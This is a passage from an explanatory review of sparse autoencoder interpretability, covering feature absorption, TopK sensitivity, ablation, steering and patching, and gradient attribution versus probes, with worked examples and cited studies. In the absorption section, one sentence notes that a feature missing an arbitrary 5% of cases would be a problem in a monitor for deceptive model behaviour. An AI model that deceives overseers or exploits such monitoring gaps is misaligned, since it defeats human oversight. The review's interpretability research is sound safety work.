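The natural dictionary has one feature for each direction. On "short", both features fire at strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2 (in units of λ). But the "short" feature could instead have the direction **s** + **t**, while the general feature does not fire on this word. The merged direction has length √2, so the penalty for firing it at strength 1 is about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct **s** + **t** exactly. Merging therefore lowers the penalty by 0.59 every time "short" appears and leaves it unchanged on other S-words.

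A simple choice of encoder weights produces this. If the general feature's encoder weights are **s** − **t**, its strength is 1 on an activation of **s** alone and (**s** − **t**) · (**s** + **t**) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

Training can also get there gradually. Let the "short" feature have the direction **t** + δ**s**, and let the general feature have encoder weights **s** − δ**t**. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty keeps falling:

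| δ | Strength of "begins with S" on "short" | Direction of the "short" feature | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | **t** | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | **t** + 0.5**s** | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | **t** + **s** | 1.41 |

Chanin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a loss that ignores the length of the directions, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1. Their proof covers only encoders and decoders of this form, so they also trained small SAEs on made-up data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

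The general feature doesn't always stop firing when the specific feature fires. In synthetic data where the general feature's true strength varied, it still fired at 0.22 alongside the specific feature when its true strength was 1, but didn't fire at all when its true strength was 0.75. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) extends this approach to 16,384 features, many in hierarchies. Because the true features are known, researchers can compute sensitivity exactly.

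Absorption is a serious problem for the view that SAEs find a network's real parts. In the example, **s** and **t** are the true directions by construction, but training still produces a different dictionary. The specificity test can't detect this because the general feature fires only on words that begin with S, and the merged feature fires only on "short".

### Absorption in a real model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B with a spelling task. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a word's first letter directly from the model's activations.

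In one SAE on an early layer, a feature seemed to represent "begins with S". Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, was 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", although the model could spell the word. Instead, a feature that responds to variants of "short" fired. This feature's direction was about a fifth as aligned with the probe's S direction as the general feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

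Ablating this "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other feature. When the researchers removed the S direction from the feature and repeated the ablation, the large effect disappeared. So the model was using first-letter information from a feature that anyone would have labelled "short".

They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and more of it in dictionaries that were larger or had fewer active features per token. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't fire at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, gives the example of a feature that fires on 95% of the tokens that begin with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. Such gaps would be a particular problem in a monitor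 for deceptive behaviour, because the feature's firings don't show which cases it misses.

### A fixed budget of active features

A TopK SAE limits the number of active features directly by keeping only the k highest-scoring features for each activation. This doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, because a merged feature takes up one of the k places instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs as well.

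A fixed budget can also cause a feature to miss its concept. Suppose k is 3 and the highest four scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.01 and 1.00. If a small change of wording lowers the third score by 0.02, it falls below the fourth and that feature becomes inactive, although the model's activation has barely changed.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by checking whether features that were active on a passage were still active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small with three dictionary sizes and three budgets. The table gives the results for rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations. It also gives the share of examples in which the scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01.

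| Budget k | Sensitivity of rare features | Near-ties at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference. Reconstruction improved as the budget k grew, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone would have selected the least reliable features. Distance from the cutoff mattered a great deal. In the paraphrase, 94% of the eighth of firings closest to the cutoff disappeared, compared with 0.6% of the eighth farthest from it.

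Features become less reliable as the budget, k, grows. The extra places go to features with low scores, and these scores are so close together that their order changes easily. Part of the decline may therefore come from weak firings that a smaller budget would have excluded from the count. Each budget also had its own SAEs, so the figures don't show how any one feature changes as k grows.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that SAEs of a given dictionary size had higher average sensitivity when they had more active features. One likely reason is that their new passages imitate text on which a feature fires more strongly, far above any cutoff. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each passage before measuring sensitivity, although their SAEs had learned to reconstruct the activations of single tokens. I wouldn't conclude from these two studies that having more active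 features generally raises or lowers sensitivity.

There is stronger evidence that firings near a cutoff are fragile. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that has a separate learned threshold for each feature instead of a fixed budget: 62% of the firings closest to the threshold disappeared, compared with 1.5% of the farthest. They also added a term to the training loss to keep a passage's active features ranked above their competitors in the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely affected reconstruction, but it didn't help in Gemma.

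Some of these dropouts are correct, because a feature for a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word.

### What a silent feature implies

Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent from the model, because of absorption and because a concept can be spread over several features. When a feature narrowly misses the cutoff, its contribution goes into the reconstruction error, so the information may also be there. A concept can even be present without having its own feature. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify.

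A better check is to train a probe on the original activations and apply it to the texts where the feature doesn't activate. If the probe detects the concept in those texts, the information is present and the feature has missed it. A failure to detect it is some evidence that the information is absent, though the model could still represent it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

The same caution applies to ablation. The "begins with S" feature is already at zero on "short", so ablating it there changes nothing. Ablating the "short" feature shows that the model does use the word's first letter, so the lack of effect from the first ablation is not evidence that the model ignores it.

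## How the causal effect of a feature is tested

To test what a feature does, researchers run a model on a text up to the layer where they trained the SAE. They change the activation there, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of an unedited run.

### Three edits to one activation

Let h be the activation of one token, zⱼ the strength at which feature j fires on it, and dⱼ the feature's direction. To move the feature to a new strength zⱼ′, researchers add a multiple of its direction:

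h′ = h + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ) dⱼ

Ablation, steering and patching all change a feature's strength, and differ only in where the new strength comes from. Suppose a feature fires at strength 4 on some token and never fires above 10 in a large sample of text.

| Edit | New strength | Change to the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Zero | −4 dⱼ |
| Steering | Ten times the maximum, 100 | +96 dⱼ |
| Patching | Its strength on another input, here 7 | +3 dⱼ |

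Ablating a sparse feature to its average strength over all tokens, instead of to zero, makes little difference. A feature that fires on one token in a thousand, with an average strength of 5 when it fires, has an average of only 0.005 over all tokens.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which compares matching features from different SAEs, uses ablation because ablation has no strength to tune. With steering, a researcher can try many strengths and report the most impressive output. Unlike steering, though, ablation can only test a feature on texts where the feature fires.

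Patching needs a pair of inputs. Hoang and Chatterjee use a test called RAVEL, in which one prompt is "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and the other is the equivalent prompt for Tokyo. If a set of features encodes the country, copying their strengths from the Tokyo run into the Paris run should make the model answer "Japan". The edit should not change the model's answers about the language and continent of Paris. An automated search over 5,000 prompts about cities looked for the smallest set of features that could do this. Depending on the SAE, it selected between 2,828 and 12,900 features from a dictionary of about 65,000, so the test measured the effect of a large group of features.

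Researchers also have to choose whether to change the feature at one token or at every token. The results can differ a lot if the model has already copied the information to later tokens.

### Keeping the reconstruction error

The formula above leaves everything except feature j alone, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. In full, with z for the list of all feature strengths and D for the matrix whose columns are the directions, the SAE's reconstruction is b + Dz and its error is e = h − (b + Dz). An edit changes z to z′, decodes the result, and adds the error back:

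h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z)

The simpler procedure is to pass b + Dz′ to the next layer in place of h. Lamsiyah and colleagues explain that this also removes e, so the measured effect combines the effect of changing the feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

The colour example from the first section shows how much this can matter. The activation was (0.8, 0.1) and only the red feature fired, giving a reconstruction of (0.7, 0) and an error of (0.1, 0.1). Suppose the rest of the model computes a single output, the first number plus five times the second.

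| Activation passed on | Output |
|---|---|
| Original, (0.8, 0.1) | 1.3 |
| Red removed, error kept, (0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 |
| Reconstruction with no feature edited, (0.7, 0) | 0.7 |
| Red removed, error lost, (0, 0) | 0 |

Removing red lowers the output by 0.7. Ablating red in the reconstruction and comparing the result with the original run would show a drop of 1.3, because the reconstruction alone lowers the output by 0.6. Reconstruction errors can also be large in practice, as they were in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet.

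Hoang and Chatterjee avoid the problem in another way, by comparing the reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one feature, so that both runs lack the error. In the example this also gives 0.7, but only because the output is linear. Suppose a later neuron passes on only the amount by which the output exceeds 1. The original run then gives 0.3 and removing red from it gives 0, so red has an effect of 0.3. Both reconstructions fall below the threshold, so comparing them shows no effect. This method isolates the feature, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that runs on reconstructions.

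### The direct effect on output scores

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In a one-layer model, a feature affects the scores almost linearly, so researchers can estimate its effect without running the model on any text. Bricken and colleagues multiply the feature's direction, dⱼ, by all the weights between the layer and the scores. If uₜ is the combined list of weights leading to token t, the direct effect of feature j on that token's score is dⱼ · uₜ per unit of the feature's strength.

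For example, let the direction be (0.6, 0.8), and let the combined weights be (3, 4) for an Arabic letter, (4, −3) for a comma and (−3, 1) for a full stop. The direct effects are then 5, 0 and −1. If the feature fires at strength 0.4, it adds 2 to the letter's score and subtracts 0.4 from the full stop's.

| Token | Score without feature | Score with feature | Probability without | Probability with |
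|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic letter | 1.0 | 3.0 | 19% | 67% |
| Comma | 2.0 | 2.0 | 52% | 24% |
| Full stop | 1.4 | 1.0 | 29% | 9% |

The comma's probability more than halves although the feature has no direct effect on it, because the probabilities must add up to one. This is one reason researchers often measure changes in scores.

The Arabic-script feature had a direct effect near zero on most tokens. The effect was much higher for a small, separate group made up of Arabic characters and the fragments from which the model builds them.

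Bricken and colleagues list three ways in which direct effects could overstate what a feature does. First, the effects may be too small to matter once multiplied by the strengths at which the feature actually fires. Second, other features may already have made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely. In the example, if other features lower the Arabic letter's score by 10, the feature still adds 2 to the score, but the letter's probability rises only from about 0.001% to 0.009%. Third, the calculation replaces the model's final normalisation step with a linear approximation, which may be inaccurate.

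In a deeper model, the direct effect also leaves out everything the later layers do in response to the feature. Templeton and colleagues therefore use a local approximation called attribution. They calculate how fast the score of interest changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction, and multiply this by the feature's strength. One calculation covers all the features, whereas ablation needs a new run for each feature at each token. On two prompts where they did both for every active feature, the correlation with ablation effect was about 0.81 for attribution and only 0.12 for the feature's strength.

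### Necessity, sufficiency and redundancy

Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an output, and turning the feature on where it was off tests whether it is sufficient. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, even in a very small system.

Suppose an output is the sum of two features, a and b, but can't go above 1:

output = min(1, a + b)

| a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
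| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a text where both features fire, ablating either a or b alone leaves the output at 1, but ablating both takes it to 0. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the output depends on neither. Attribution also misses the effect because the output is flat around a + b = 2. Both attributions are therefore zero, and adding them gives a predicted effect of zero for removing the pair.

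Each feature is sufficient in this example, since turning on either one alone brings the output to 1. If the output is instead max(0, a + b − 1), each feature is necessary but not sufficient, because ablating either one removes the output completely but neither can produce it alone. So a result about necessity or sufficiency holds only for the edits and contexts tested, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out.

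Redundancy of the first kind can easily occur in language models. An SAE may split one concept over several features. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a chatbot's assistant persona, adds that the same information can sit at several tokens, each with its own features. If researchers remove it at one token, the model can recover it from another. The study therefore relies on steering, which adds a signal and so still works when other features carry the same one. Steering is a reasonable way to find out what a feature can do, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on the feature, whereas a successful ablation would.

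Steering can even work on a concept for which ablation has exactly zero effect. Suppose a network represents one concept as +1 on a line and another as −1, and an SAE feature points in the positive direction. The feature is active at +1 but is zero at −1, because the encoder turns negative numbers into zero, so ablating it there does nothing. If a researcher sets the feature to −1 on an input with neither concept, the activation moves to the point that represents the second concept.

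In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found that ablating a feature can have no effect even when steering with it has a strong one. Bal used a toy network that represented 22 properties along known directions, and looked for SAE features that lay along the same lines. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features never fired when their property was present. In a badly trained one, 17 of the 22 never did. For five pairs of opposite directions, ablation had no effect, while steering with the same feature changed the target output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs. The network had only eight dimensions, so these figures don't show how often the results differ this way in language models.

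### Ablating and pinning the Arabic-script feature

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the Arabic-script feature. They first subtracted its contribution from every token of a text and ran the rest of the model. In a short passage on which the feature fired throughout, this made the model worse at predicting every Arabic token and better at predicting the full stop. Across the range of strengths they showed, the feature helped the model predict Arabic script, and helped more when it fired more strongly. The only tokens it made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

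For the second test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model then produced text that fitted the Arabic-script label.

The ablation is the more informative test because it removes the feature from texts where it normally fires, at its normal strength. It shows that the unedited model's predictions benefited from this direction. The results also agree with the direct effects that Bricken and colleagues calculated from the weights, so the feature is unlikely to be merely a pattern in the text. But the model had only one layer, so no later layer could compensate for a missing feature or transform its effect.

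### Steering and ablation in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested steering on a production model. They set a feature to a chosen value at every token, left the reconstruction error unchanged, and generated text from the model.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation made the model begin to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping the transit infrastructure feature at five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge when it otherwise would not have. The researchers had labelled these features using only the texts that activate them, and then clamped them in conversations where they were inactive. The labels therefore correctly predicted effects that had not been used to choose them.

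Templeton and colleagues steered the code-error feature in both directions. Setting it to a high positive value on correct code made the model produce a false error message. Setting it to a large negative value on code with a bug made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. When the prompt also ended with ">>>", which marks the start of a new line, the model rewrote the code correctly. The researchers say that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

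These results are striking, and random damage to the model couldn't easily explain them. But Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a feature outside its observed range to get interesting behaviour, and typically tried values from −10 to 10 times its observed maximum. They suspect such extreme values are needed because related features normally fire together, while steering changes only one. At around 100 times the maximum in either direction, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token forever.

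Negative values are even harder to interpret. The encoder never gives a feature a negative strength, so a large negative value does more than remove the feature. It may cancel other features that carry the same information, or it may add whatever lies in the opposite direction, as in Bal's toy network. *Many Are My Names* reports features whose two directions promote seemingly unrelated behaviour. For example, some features for narrative text bring out the assistant persona when steered negatively. Setting the code-error feature to zero on buggy code would be a cleaner test of whether the model uses it to recognise the bug.

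Templeton and colleagues did ablate features at their normal strengths in a few other cases. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They measured how much each ablation reduced the gap between the model's scores for Sacramento, the right answer, and Albany, its most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. These are plausible intermediate steps, and most would have been hard to find by activation strength alone. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines the wider problem of choosing features to edit by how they correlate with an outcome.

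A second prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. Both prompts are about the same player, so this is good evidence that the ablations identified steps specific to each question. However, Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other alternative answers, the method sometimes found features broadly related to trivia or geography.

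### Single-token features in six models

A few chosen examples can't show how features behave in general. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran ablations on a much larger scale, using features that each fire on one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Such a feature is hard to mislabel, and the obvious output to measure is the score of the token it fires on.

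The study used 3.9 million features from SAEs for six models. For the ablations, the team selected features whose directions pointed unusually clearly at one token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the model. This left between 1 and 328 features per layer. They ablated each one wherever it fired in 4,096 passages and averaged the change in its token's score. For comparison, they ablated randomly chosen features of similar strength from the same SAE at the same places.

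The test covered 208 layers across seven pairings of a model with a set of SAEs. In 178 of these layers, ablating single-token features lowered their tokens' scores significantly more than ablating the comparison features did. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest Gemma model.

The effect is consistent but mostly small. In six of the seven pairings, the median feature lowered its token's score by between 0.002 and 0.03. If the other scores stay the same, that reduces the token's odds by 0.2% to 3%. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the median drop of 0.37 reduces the odds by about 31%. The comparison features had almost no effect in any pairing, which is why such small differences are statistically significant.

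The feature fires when the model has just read "triangle", but the measured score is for "triangle" as the *next* token. A model probably doesn't use a word mainly to predict the same word again, so removing the feature could have a larger effect than these figures suggest, and that effect could appear in the scores for other tokens.

The selection method may also have favoured the result, because a direction that points at a token's embedding might affect that token's score whatever the feature's role. Cho and colleagues checked this by ablating other features whose directions came as close as possible to the same embeddings. Single-token features still had significantly larger effects in eight of the nine layers they tested. However, the comparison was not perfectly matched, and pointing towards the embedding clearly accounts for part of the effect. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, ablating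 the other features lowered the scores by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features.

### How much a single ablation removes

Cho and colleagues also looked for redundancy. They ranked all tokens by score, using the activation at the layer of the ablation, and counted a feature as "recovered" if its token's rank stayed within twice its original value, such as a fall from 10th to 20th place. With LlamaScope, a published collection of SAEs, 96–98% of features recovered. With GemmaScope, a similar collection for Gemma models, 62–71% recovered in the two Gemma-2 models and 91% in Gemma-3-1B.

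Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery as a sign that other features carry the same token. This is plausible because the ranking uses the same activation from which they removed the feature, so the information must still be there, though it could be in the reconstruction error instead of other features. But an ablation that does nothing also counts as a recovery, and the recovery rate for random comparison features was more than 99.9%. Rank is also a coarse measure, because a token with a large lead can lose much of its score and stay in first place. This may explain how the features of Llama-3.1-8B combine the largest drops in score with nearly complete recovery.

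It is also unclear whether the difference comes from the SAEs or from the models, because the study used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model of the same design, and GemmaScope only on Gemma models.

Comparisons within one model are more convincing. For Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues had two sets of SAEs and could find features for the same token in both. At layer 22, ablating the feature for "al" lowered that token's score by 0.38 with one set and by 2.72 with the other. The model was the same, so the difference must come from how each SAE divides up the activation. In another comparison, they used TopK SAEs that allowed different numbers of active features on each token:

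| Active features allowed | Average change in the token's score |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

When a dictionary has more features, each one probably carries less of the information, so removing it has less effect. A small ablation effect may therefore reflect the dictionary more than the model. SAEs that use a learned threshold for each feature showed no such trend.

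In the Gemma models, ablations in late layers usually changed the output score much more than ablations in early layers, but early ablations caused more disruption in the layers between the ablation and the output. A test that measures only the final score will therefore tend to underrate early features.

### Controls for a causal claim

The simplest control is a null edit, in which the new feature strengths equal the old ones. The error-preserving formula should then return exactly the original activation. If the output changes, either the code has a mistake or the procedure has discarded the reconstruction error.

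Any large enough push may disturb a model, whatever its direction. Researchers can check for this by adding random vectors of the same length as the edit, which is |zⱼ′ − zⱼ| times the length of dⱼ. This check matters much more when the result is a number, such as a fall in accuracy, than when a model starts claiming to be a bridge. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), random vectors scored 13.4% on a measure of successful steering. Features from all 15 dictionaries did better, so their directions carried real information. But retraining an SAE with only a different random seed moved its score by up to 18.4 percentage points. On average, the dictionaries also did worse than using the difference between the average activations of two groups of inputs, which takes much less compute.

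Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison for seven features that had already steered Claude successfully. Directions calculated from a few example texts worked about as well in two cases but were not useful in the other five. Since they chose cases where the features worked, the comparison favours the features. They also note that such directions might do as well or better with more examples.

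Edits should also use values that occur naturally, as ablation and patching do. Even then, the combination of values may be unnatural. For example, real text might never activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature at an ordinary strength in the middle of a cake recipe with no other San Francisco feature active. An edit that looks natural can still produce the right output through a route that the unedited model doesn't use.

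Finally, researchers need to measure what else the ablation changed. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which proposes a different kind of SAE, separates the intended change in the target class's scores from the unintended change in all other scores. As the researchers removed more features, the ratio of intended to unintended change fell towards 1 for a standard SAE. With 500 features removed, the intended effect was about the same size for the standard and the new SAE. The standard one did worse because its side effects were larger, which measuring only the target scores would not have shown. Large side effects don't cancel the intended effect, but they count against the claim that the features concern only the target.

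A test can also miss a feature's effect because of the output it measures. Hoang and Chatterjee removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in all the scores. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. Features involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt had especially scattered effects, as expected if they help with whichever word the model is copying. Such a feature's average effect on any single token could be close to zero across many prompts, even if the model depends on the feature every time.

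Results can also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a study in which editing a group of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B improved a classification score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another. To avoid chance results, *Many Are My Names* counts a steering effect only if it appears both when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples at random.

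## Why a feature that tracks a concept may not drive the matching behaviour

A feature's specificity depends on the text and on the layers that produce its activation, while its causal effect depends on what later layers do with that activation. A feature can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

Both kinds of disagreement occur in PolarBERT, a small transformer that processes light pulses from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on this model in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. PolarBERT condenses each event into 256 numbers, which a small network called the direction head uses to estimate where the neutrino came from.

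One SAE feature fires on bright events with few noise-prone pulses. It scores 0.91 at telling these events from dim, noisy ones, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But setting it to zero raised the error in the estimated direction by only 0.03°, about as much as removing unrelated features that fire equally often. For comparison, replacing all 256 numbers with their averages shifted the estimate by 56°. Another feature's average strength rises with brightness, but it scores only 0.53 at telling bright events from dim ones. Setting it to zero still raised the error by 15° on bright events and 11° on dim ones.

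| Specific | Causal under ablation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Arabic-script feature in the one-layer language model |
| Yes | No | The feature for bright, clean events, tested on the direction head |
| No | Yes | The feature whose average strength rises with brightness |
| No | No | A feature that never fires, like 65% of those in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary |

### Why observations alone can't settle the effect

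Suppose a network holds the same fact in two numbers, a and b, which are equal on every natural text. A feature that responds to a tracks the fact perfectly. The later layers might use a, b or the average of the two:

| What the later layers compute | Output when a = b = 3 | Output after raising a alone to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 4 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| (a + b)/2 | 3 | 3.5 |

The three networks behave identically on every natural text, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more text. But raising *a* by 1 changes the output by 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on the network.

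Other effects are possible too. For any number t, the output ta + (1 − t)b equals the shared value whenever a = b, but raising a alone by 1 changes the output by t. Since t can be zero, negative or as large as we like, the observations don't determine even the sign of the effect.

### The general result

Guo, Li and Chen generalise this example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026). They write H for a prompt's activations and F(H) for the output that the later layers compute from them, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An edit adds Δ(H) to the activations. Its approximate average effect, which they call its attribution, is

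α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here ∇F is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes, and E is the average over prompts. The result rests on these assumptions:

- The later layers compute a fixed function F, and the edit keeps the SAE's reconstruction error.
- The score used to find features compares activations with the model's own output, possibly with added noise that averages to zero.
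- F has a continuous gradient and does not grow too fast.
- The possible functions include F and remain possible after adding any linear function or constant.

Let V be the set of directions we can build by combining differences between activations that actually occur. By the proposition, if the average edit has any component outside V, the observations are compatible with every value of α.

The proof adds a term to F that natural inputs can't reveal. Choose a direction ζ perpendicular to V and an activation x₁ that occurs in the data, and define

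G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

For any activation x that occurs, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G matches F. But the gradient of G is the gradient of F plus ζ, so the attribution changes by ζ times the average edit. Scaling ζ can therefore give the attribution any value. The edit's full effect changes by the same amount, so the problem isn't limited to the approximation.

In the example with a and b, V is the line where both change equally. Adding t(a − b) to the output b gives ta + (1 − t)b, which is the family of networks described earlier.

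The proposition shows that no score calculated from activations and outputs, including correlations, rank tests and differences between averages, can determine the effect without further assumptions. It does not show that the effect is unknowable. The proposition no longer applies if the text is varied enough for the activations to spread in every direction. In the experiments, though, each group of comparable prompts contained at most 11, so V had at most ten dimensions, and steering edits typically lay almost entirely outside it.

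### Estimating the effect from gradients

Researchers with the model's weights don't need to infer F from the model's outputs. Guo and colleagues recommend computing the gradient directly, which takes one backward pass per prompt, and multiplying it by the edit. Templeton and colleagues used the same kind of approximation to rank features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

The alternative is to fit a linear probe that predicts the output from the activation's component along the feature's direction, and treat the slope as the effect of an edit. Guo and colleagues prove that the difference between this prediction and the attribution splits exactly into three parts:

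- **Curvature.** Suppose the output is flat near 0 when the component is 0, and flat near 1 when it is 10. A line through these points has a slope of 0.1, but a small edit at either end does nothing.
- **Omitted variables.** If a and b always move together and the output depends only on b, a probe on a has a slope of 1. Editing a has no effect.
- **Edits that vary with sensitivity.** Suppose a feature fires at strength 1 on half the prompts, where the output's sensitivity to it is 2, and that both are zero elsewhere. Multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity predicts that ablation changes the output by −0.5 × 1 = −0.5. The true average is −1.

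Experiments in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B compared two predictions of a feature's effect, its attribution and its probe slope, with the effects of real edits. The tasks included recalling capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. For small steering edits, the median ratio of the real effect to the attribution was 1.00 in all four models. For features selected for their large probe slopes, the slopes were typically 130 to 400 times the real effect.

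When ablating a single feature changed the output, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for probes. The probe figure is below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe uses only the last token, so it predicts no change for a feature that fires only earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, 29–37% of the selected features had a probe prediction near zero despite a noticeable attribution. Averaging over tokens fixed most of this problem, but the probes still overestimated the effects.

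One example shows how ranking features by importance can mislead. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. An importance score based on activations and outputs selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the answer. Ablating the 23rd, an edit a quarter of the size, raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the correct answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

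The broader comparison, which covers 28 cases, is better evidence. Steering with features at their highest observed strength showed that attribution had correctly picked out the most influential candidate in 16 cases, the importance score in 3, and the probe slope in 1.

Gradient-based attributions reliably estimate a feature's effect only for modest edits. When a feature was set to five times its maximum activation, the real effect usually differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. The method therefore wouldn't reliably predict the result of clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. Even a correct prediction doesn't show that a feature is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

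*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several steering methods and tasks, that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores was not the best approach. Features whose directions are close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding them to the selection in case the SAE has split one concept among them.

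Before SAEs became popular, researchers had already seen this gap between tracking a concept and driving behaviour in work on probes. In amnesic probing, they remove the information that a probe detects and measure how the model's behaviour changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount the finding that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the task depends on that information. They then examine a narrower question, whether the SAE features closest to a probe direction that affects behaviour are responsible for that direction's effect.

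### Features that detect inputs and features that shape outputs

A feature may respond to a word in the text, make the model more likely to write that word, or both. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these roles separately. They start from the tokens on which the feature has the largest positive direct effect. The *input score* measures how well these tokens match the ones on which the feature fires. The *output score* measures how well they match what the model generates when someone steers with the feature.

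Suppose a feature's direction most strongly promotes the words "France" and "French". The feature has a high input score if it also fires on those words, and a high output score if turning it up makes the model write about France.

Features with high output scores were much better for steering. Those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they appeared relevant to the target concept. A feature chosen by reading its top examples may therefore steer poorly. The experiments covered only Gemma 2 models and steered with one feature at a time.

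A model may use a feature even if steering with it works poorly. For example, a feature that fires on "France" could help the model answer "Paris" to a question about capitals without making it write "France" more often.

Hoang and Chatterjee study a more extreme case, in which a feature has no fixed word to promote. They call features *value-like* if they are tied to stable facts, such as which country a city is in, and *pointer-like* if they support an operation, such as copying, on whatever the prompt contains. In one of their copying tasks, a random sequence of words is followed by another word. When the sequence appears again, the model should repeat the word that followed it.

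To find pointer-like features in Gemma-2-2B, they looked for features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of a task's examples. They did this for four tasks and three types of SAE, then ablated each selected set together. As controls, they ablated equally large sets of other features with similar firing rates and strengths. Accuracy was 100% before ablation, because they kept only examples that the model answered correctly. These results are for the TopK SAE:

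| Task | Features ablated | Accuracy | Average accuracy with control features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word after a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Find the label that the prompt assigns to certain words | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translate a word | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Ablating the selected sets of features lowered accuracy more than ablating the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although the gap was sometimes small. In the SAE with the ReLU encoder, accuracy was 95.7% after ablating five copying features and 98.3% after ablating the controls.

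When Hoang and Chatterjee examined the 239 pointer-like features one at a time, only 3 changed the output scores in one consistent direction. An output score based on a fixed list of tokens would probably miss the others, although the group is clearly important.

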